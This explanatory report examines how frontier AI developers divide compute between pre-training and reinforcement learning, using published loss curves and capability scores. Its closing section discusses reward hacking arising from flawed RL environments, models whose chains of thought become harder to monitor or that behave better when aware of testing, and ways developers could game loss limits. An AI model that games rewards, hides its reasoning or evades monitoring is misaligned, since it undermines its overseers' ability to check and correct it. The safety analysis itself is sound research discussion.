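Mixing in ordinary text reduces such losses. In Song and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the puzzles during pre-training predicted general text about as well as a model trained without them, whereas training on the puzzles in a separate stage made prediction clearly worse. Qi and colleagues likewise preserved more general ability by adding 8 billion tokens of web text to 42 billion of mathematics. The best amount of web text is uncertain. With zero, 1.6, 8 and 16 billion tokens of it, their models scored 19%, 16%, 21% and 15% on a corrected version of GSM8K, an irregular pattern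 that may be partly noise.

Adding more reasoning data eventually stops helping. Wang and colleagues found that raising the share of questions and answers above 30% of the mid-training mix brought little further gain after RL, which they attribute to repetitive material. Long solutions also made answers suddenly grow longer and accuracy drop during RL. Raising the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens stabilized training. In *EvoLM*, repeating the SFT examples improved mathematics scores for about eight passes, but scores on other subjects peaked after two to four. RL also added less to models that had made more passes.

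## How do frontier developers divide training, and what do their figures show?

Frontier developers rarely disclose how they divide training compute, and the few ratios they have published are hard to compare. But in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published several years of pre-training losses for their models. Comparing those losses with capability scores gives indirect evidence of what each stage has contributed.

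### The few published ratios

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-documented case. Its RL run took 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, but the ratio in FLOPs was probably several times smaller. Suppose its 5.3 million rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, for 53 billion tokens in total. With the chess study's FLOP counts per token ($10N$ for RL, $6N$ for pre-training) and 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens, the ratio is

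$$\frac{10N \times 5.3\times10^{10}}{6N \times 1.48\times10^{13}} \approx 0.6\%$$

The average length is a guess, but doubling it would raise the ratio only to 1.2%.

Later figures are higher and less precise. xAI's chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek's V3.2 technical report, from December 2025, put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. In February 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model had used more compute than pre-training the base model.

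| Model or company | Date | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% of pre-training | RL only, in GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% of pre-training | RL only, read from a launch chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% of pre-training | All post-training, by cost |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than 100% of pre-training | All post-training |
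| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | End of 2026 | More than half of all compute | Post-training, an outside estimate that Lambert cites |

A ratio of 100% corresponds to an RL share of 50%, well above 20% to 28%, the best range for small models under the chess law. This doesn't show that xAI chose badly, because in the toy model with a best share of 25%, choosing 50% wasted only about an eighth of the compute. A developer could therefore be far from the best split and hardly notice. Cursor's ratio also depends on how much compute went into pre-training its base model, since a ratio above 100% is easier to reach when that amount is small.

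Unlike the other rows, the last row gives shares of a company's total compute, which includes many experiments that never become part of a released model. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs each to train, and many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. For comparison, Ord's figures for GPT-4 imply about 6 × 10²⁵. Anthropic still needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL, so its company-wide split is weak evidence of the split within one training run.

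### OpenAI's loss figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks pre-training supplies most of the intelligence in modern AI systems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that later methods are "mostly *harnessing*" what a model acquires by learning to predict a very large body of data. Raschka (2026) divides the work similarly in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, where he writes that pre-training gives the model knowledge, while SFT and RLVR let it use that knowledge.

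To support the argument, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of code held back from training. The table lists some of them, as reported by overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 凤凰网. The last column is $e^{-L}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the true next tokens.

| Base model | Loss | Average probability |
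|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

These small differences multiply with each token. Over 100 tokens of typical code from this set, GPT-6.2 Astra's base model gives the true continuation about 9 billion times the probability that GPT-3.5's does. Such a gain can greatly improve coverage, although RL benefits from a higher probability of good answers rather than of existing code.

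Pachocki also links particular losses to particular abilities. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and the post predicts further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki observed the link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematics only afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The link also does not show that pre-training alone produced the mathematics, since OpenAI's reasoning models also go through RL.

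According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also wrote in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss. This does not necessarily conflict with RPT and RLP, which trained models to predict text better after thinking. OpenAI's figures describe base models before RL, while those methods needed special training and up to thousands of tokens of thought per prediction.

### A much faster fall in 2026

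METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the figures two days after OpenAI released them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop as large as the one between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra would take more than six years at the old rate and 11 months at the new one.

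The factor of seven is uncertain. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, and the fit leaves out the unreleased one. 凤凰网 reports that METR puts the acceleration at roughly 4 to 10 times. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI acknowledged having little held-out data. He also notes that Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though he doubts this himself.

OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could also have distorted the early part of the curve. Tokens that contain more text are usually harder to predict, so without a correction the newer model's loss would be too high. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

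The test set is code, which is another possible problem because recent models train on more code and so should improve more on it than on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had strongly correlated losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. This makes the choice of code less worrying, though OpenAI's training data may differ from that of the open models.

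If the acceleration is real, OpenAI may just have been catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pre-training, applied a backlog of improvements and then used compute it could not use well before. The pace would slow again once the backlog ran out.

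Anthropic's figures support this explanation to some extent. In reply to OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The values are not comparable with OpenAI's because each company measures loss on its own code, but it is possible to check whether Anthropic's loss sped up by a similar factor. The rates below use the losses that 凤凰网 reports and compare only the first and last model in each period:

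| Period | Models | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2026 | Claude 1 to Mythos Preview | 0.020 |
| April to November 2026 | Mythos Preview to best internal model | 0.043 |

凤凰网 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026. By these figures, the rate roughly doubled, and part of that increase comes from comparing a released model with an internal one. This is far below OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, much of which is probably due to circumstances specific to OpenAI.

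Neither curve shows the returns to compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOPs, which would also help in working out the best split. Loss can fall quickly because a developer uses more compute or because better methods get more out of each FLOP. In the toy model, an efficiency gain that multiplies all pre-training compute by the same factor leaves the best RL share unchanged. So a fast fall in loss doesn't by itself justify moving compute from RL back to pre-training.

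### Models with equal losses can differ greatly in ability

Anthropic scores models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Kaplan uses these scores to argue that loss does not capture most of what large-scale RL contributes. The figures below come from 凤凰网. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the same scores, apart from rounding.

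| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

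RL accounts for only part of these gaps, because o1 and o3 also use more compute per question than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which answer without a long chain of thought. Karan and Du showed that a base model can get much of the benefit of a modest RL run from extra sampling alone, so a fairer test would give GPT-4o as many tokens per question as o1. Even that test would not completely separate the effects of RL and extra compute, because RL teaches a model to use the extra tokens well, and GPT-4o might waste most of them.

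Differences in reasoning may also explain why progress on the loss sped up in 2026 without a matching speedup in general capability indexes. In a research note from December 5, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

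OpenAI's models gained capability more slowly during the period with most of the progress in pre-training, even though OpenAI presumably kept improving RL as well. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months with almost no change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, it rose by 27 points in 19 months while the loss fell by 0.141. The GPT-4o to o3 period included the one-time gain from introducing long reasoning.

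Ivanov estimated how much capability grows without any improvement in loss. The 19 open-weight reasoning models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted their ECI scores with

$$\text{ECI} = \alpha - \beta L + \gamma t$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and $t$ is the release date in years. The term $\gamma$ is the yearly gain at a fixed loss, which came to 6.9 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points per year overall, so about 52% of that pace did not depend on lower loss. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%.

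The 52% includes everything after pre-training, not just RL. Better SFT data, imitation of stronger models and longer reasoning all raise $\gamma$. The formula also leaves out interactions between the stages, though the chess law implies that a lower loss can make RL more effective. Still, the estimate shows that neither stage accounts for nearly all of the recent progress among open models.

### Did RL speed up each company once?

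Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to RL and reasoning models. Growth in a separate METR measure of capability accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist broke this trend down by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which then pulled ahead of the rest. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, when they too sped up by a factor of about two.

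nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL on reasoning caused both OpenAI's acceleration and Anthropic's, which came later because Anthropic adopted it later. Some people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, which help its staff develop new models. But no one explained OpenAI's acceleration that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. If each company got a single boost from adopting RL, the industry has not doubled its pace twice in succession, and there is less reason to expect a third doubling.

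The loss figures for OpenAI's models fit this explanation well. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses but very different scores, which is the pattern RL and longer reasoning would produce.

Anthropic's case is less clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 7.6 points more than 3.6 Sonnet at the same loss, so post-training was already producing large gains well before late 2025. RL can still explain the later acceleration if Anthropic began with modest runs and scaled them up towards the end of the year, but outsiders can't check this without the company's figures for RL compute.

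Pre-training is a rival explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits Anthropic's scores with a jump at the arrival of the Mythos model family, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, which is consistent with a better base model contributing to such a jump. Its three unreleased models also improved on both measures together:

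| Internal model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

This pattern is unlike that of the three Sonnet models, whose scores rose while their loss stayed the same. Anthropic's progress in 2026 therefore cannot all be a delayed effect of RL. Post-training still mattered, since Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher than the August model with almost the same loss.

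The coding-agent explanation also has a problem, because agents should have helped OpenAI too. But nostalgebraist finds only one acceleration in OpenAI's scores. OpenAI's loss did fall faster in 2026, but the backlog of pre-training improvements could explain this. RL therefore explains OpenAI's 2024 acceleration well and plausibly explains part of Anthropic's.

### What would a limit on pre-training loss do?

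These figures matter for safety as well as for budgets. Pachocki suggests that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is useful here because it reflects a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a maximum score as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before RL begins, when they can still decide what to do with the model.

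According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Pachocki accepts that loss is an imperfect measure because it depends on the test data and tokenizer, nobody knows how low it can go, and it may be too remote from practical abilities.

Kaplan welcomes the proposal but gives three reasons not to rely on loss alone. The first is that loss doesn't measure the gains from RL. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5, at 0.876, would have broken the limit, while the more capable o3, at 0.902, would have passed. If Ivanov's 52% applied to frontier developers, such a limit would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers under a limit would put more effort into post-training than they did in the period Ivanov studied.

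The second is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. 凤凰网 lists several of Kaplan's examples:

- changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training
- adding other training objectives besides next-token prediction
- leaving a mismatch between the format of the training text and that of the test

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z, which has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by raising it. Lowering a score on a broad capability index is harder, because the developer would have to release a worse product or lie about the results.

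Kaplan's third concern is that limiting only pre-training would push developers towards more RL. They might start from a smaller base model and train it much harder, or quietly move some next-token prediction into the RL stage. The second option would be hard to rule out, since training on successful rollouts can be mathematically identical to next-token training. An enforceable limit would need to define precisely where pre-training ends.

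More RL could be dangerous because it reinforces whatever the environment rewards. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and Kaplan warns that under intensive training, a mistake in even one reward can lead to misaligned behaviour or a general tendency to pursue high scores. The mechanism is the same as in reward hacking, but the habit may also spread to other tasks. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to flawed environments.

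Kaplan also offers evidence that better base models behave better. Anthropic put four models through the same post-training process and gave each a misalignment score in an automated audit, where lower is better:

| Model, from weakest base to strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve with the base model, but they don't measure the effect of more RL. To measure it, Anthropic would have to give the same base model different amounts of RL and audit each version. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence only suggestive. Mowshowitz agrees that more RL tends to make alignment worse, but thinks Kaplan takes these audit scores too literally.

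Stronger pre-training carries a different risk, that models become harder to monitor. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chains of thought, and a stronger base model can do more without writing its reasoning down. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's finding that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks with no chain of thought. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. A weaker base model with more RL might therefore be easier to monitor, even if its goals were worse. Kaplan replies that better pre-training also improves the models that do the monitoring, and he considers unrestricted RL the greater risk. Neither company has published an experiment directly comparing the two risks.

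Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan still considers loss a far better guide to capability than total training compute. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs to define frontier models, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

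Developers can make most of these additional measurements only after RL, when their staff could already use the model. Kaplan therefore wants independent evaluators inside each company to test unreleased models. The news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) also connects the plan to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait several days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.
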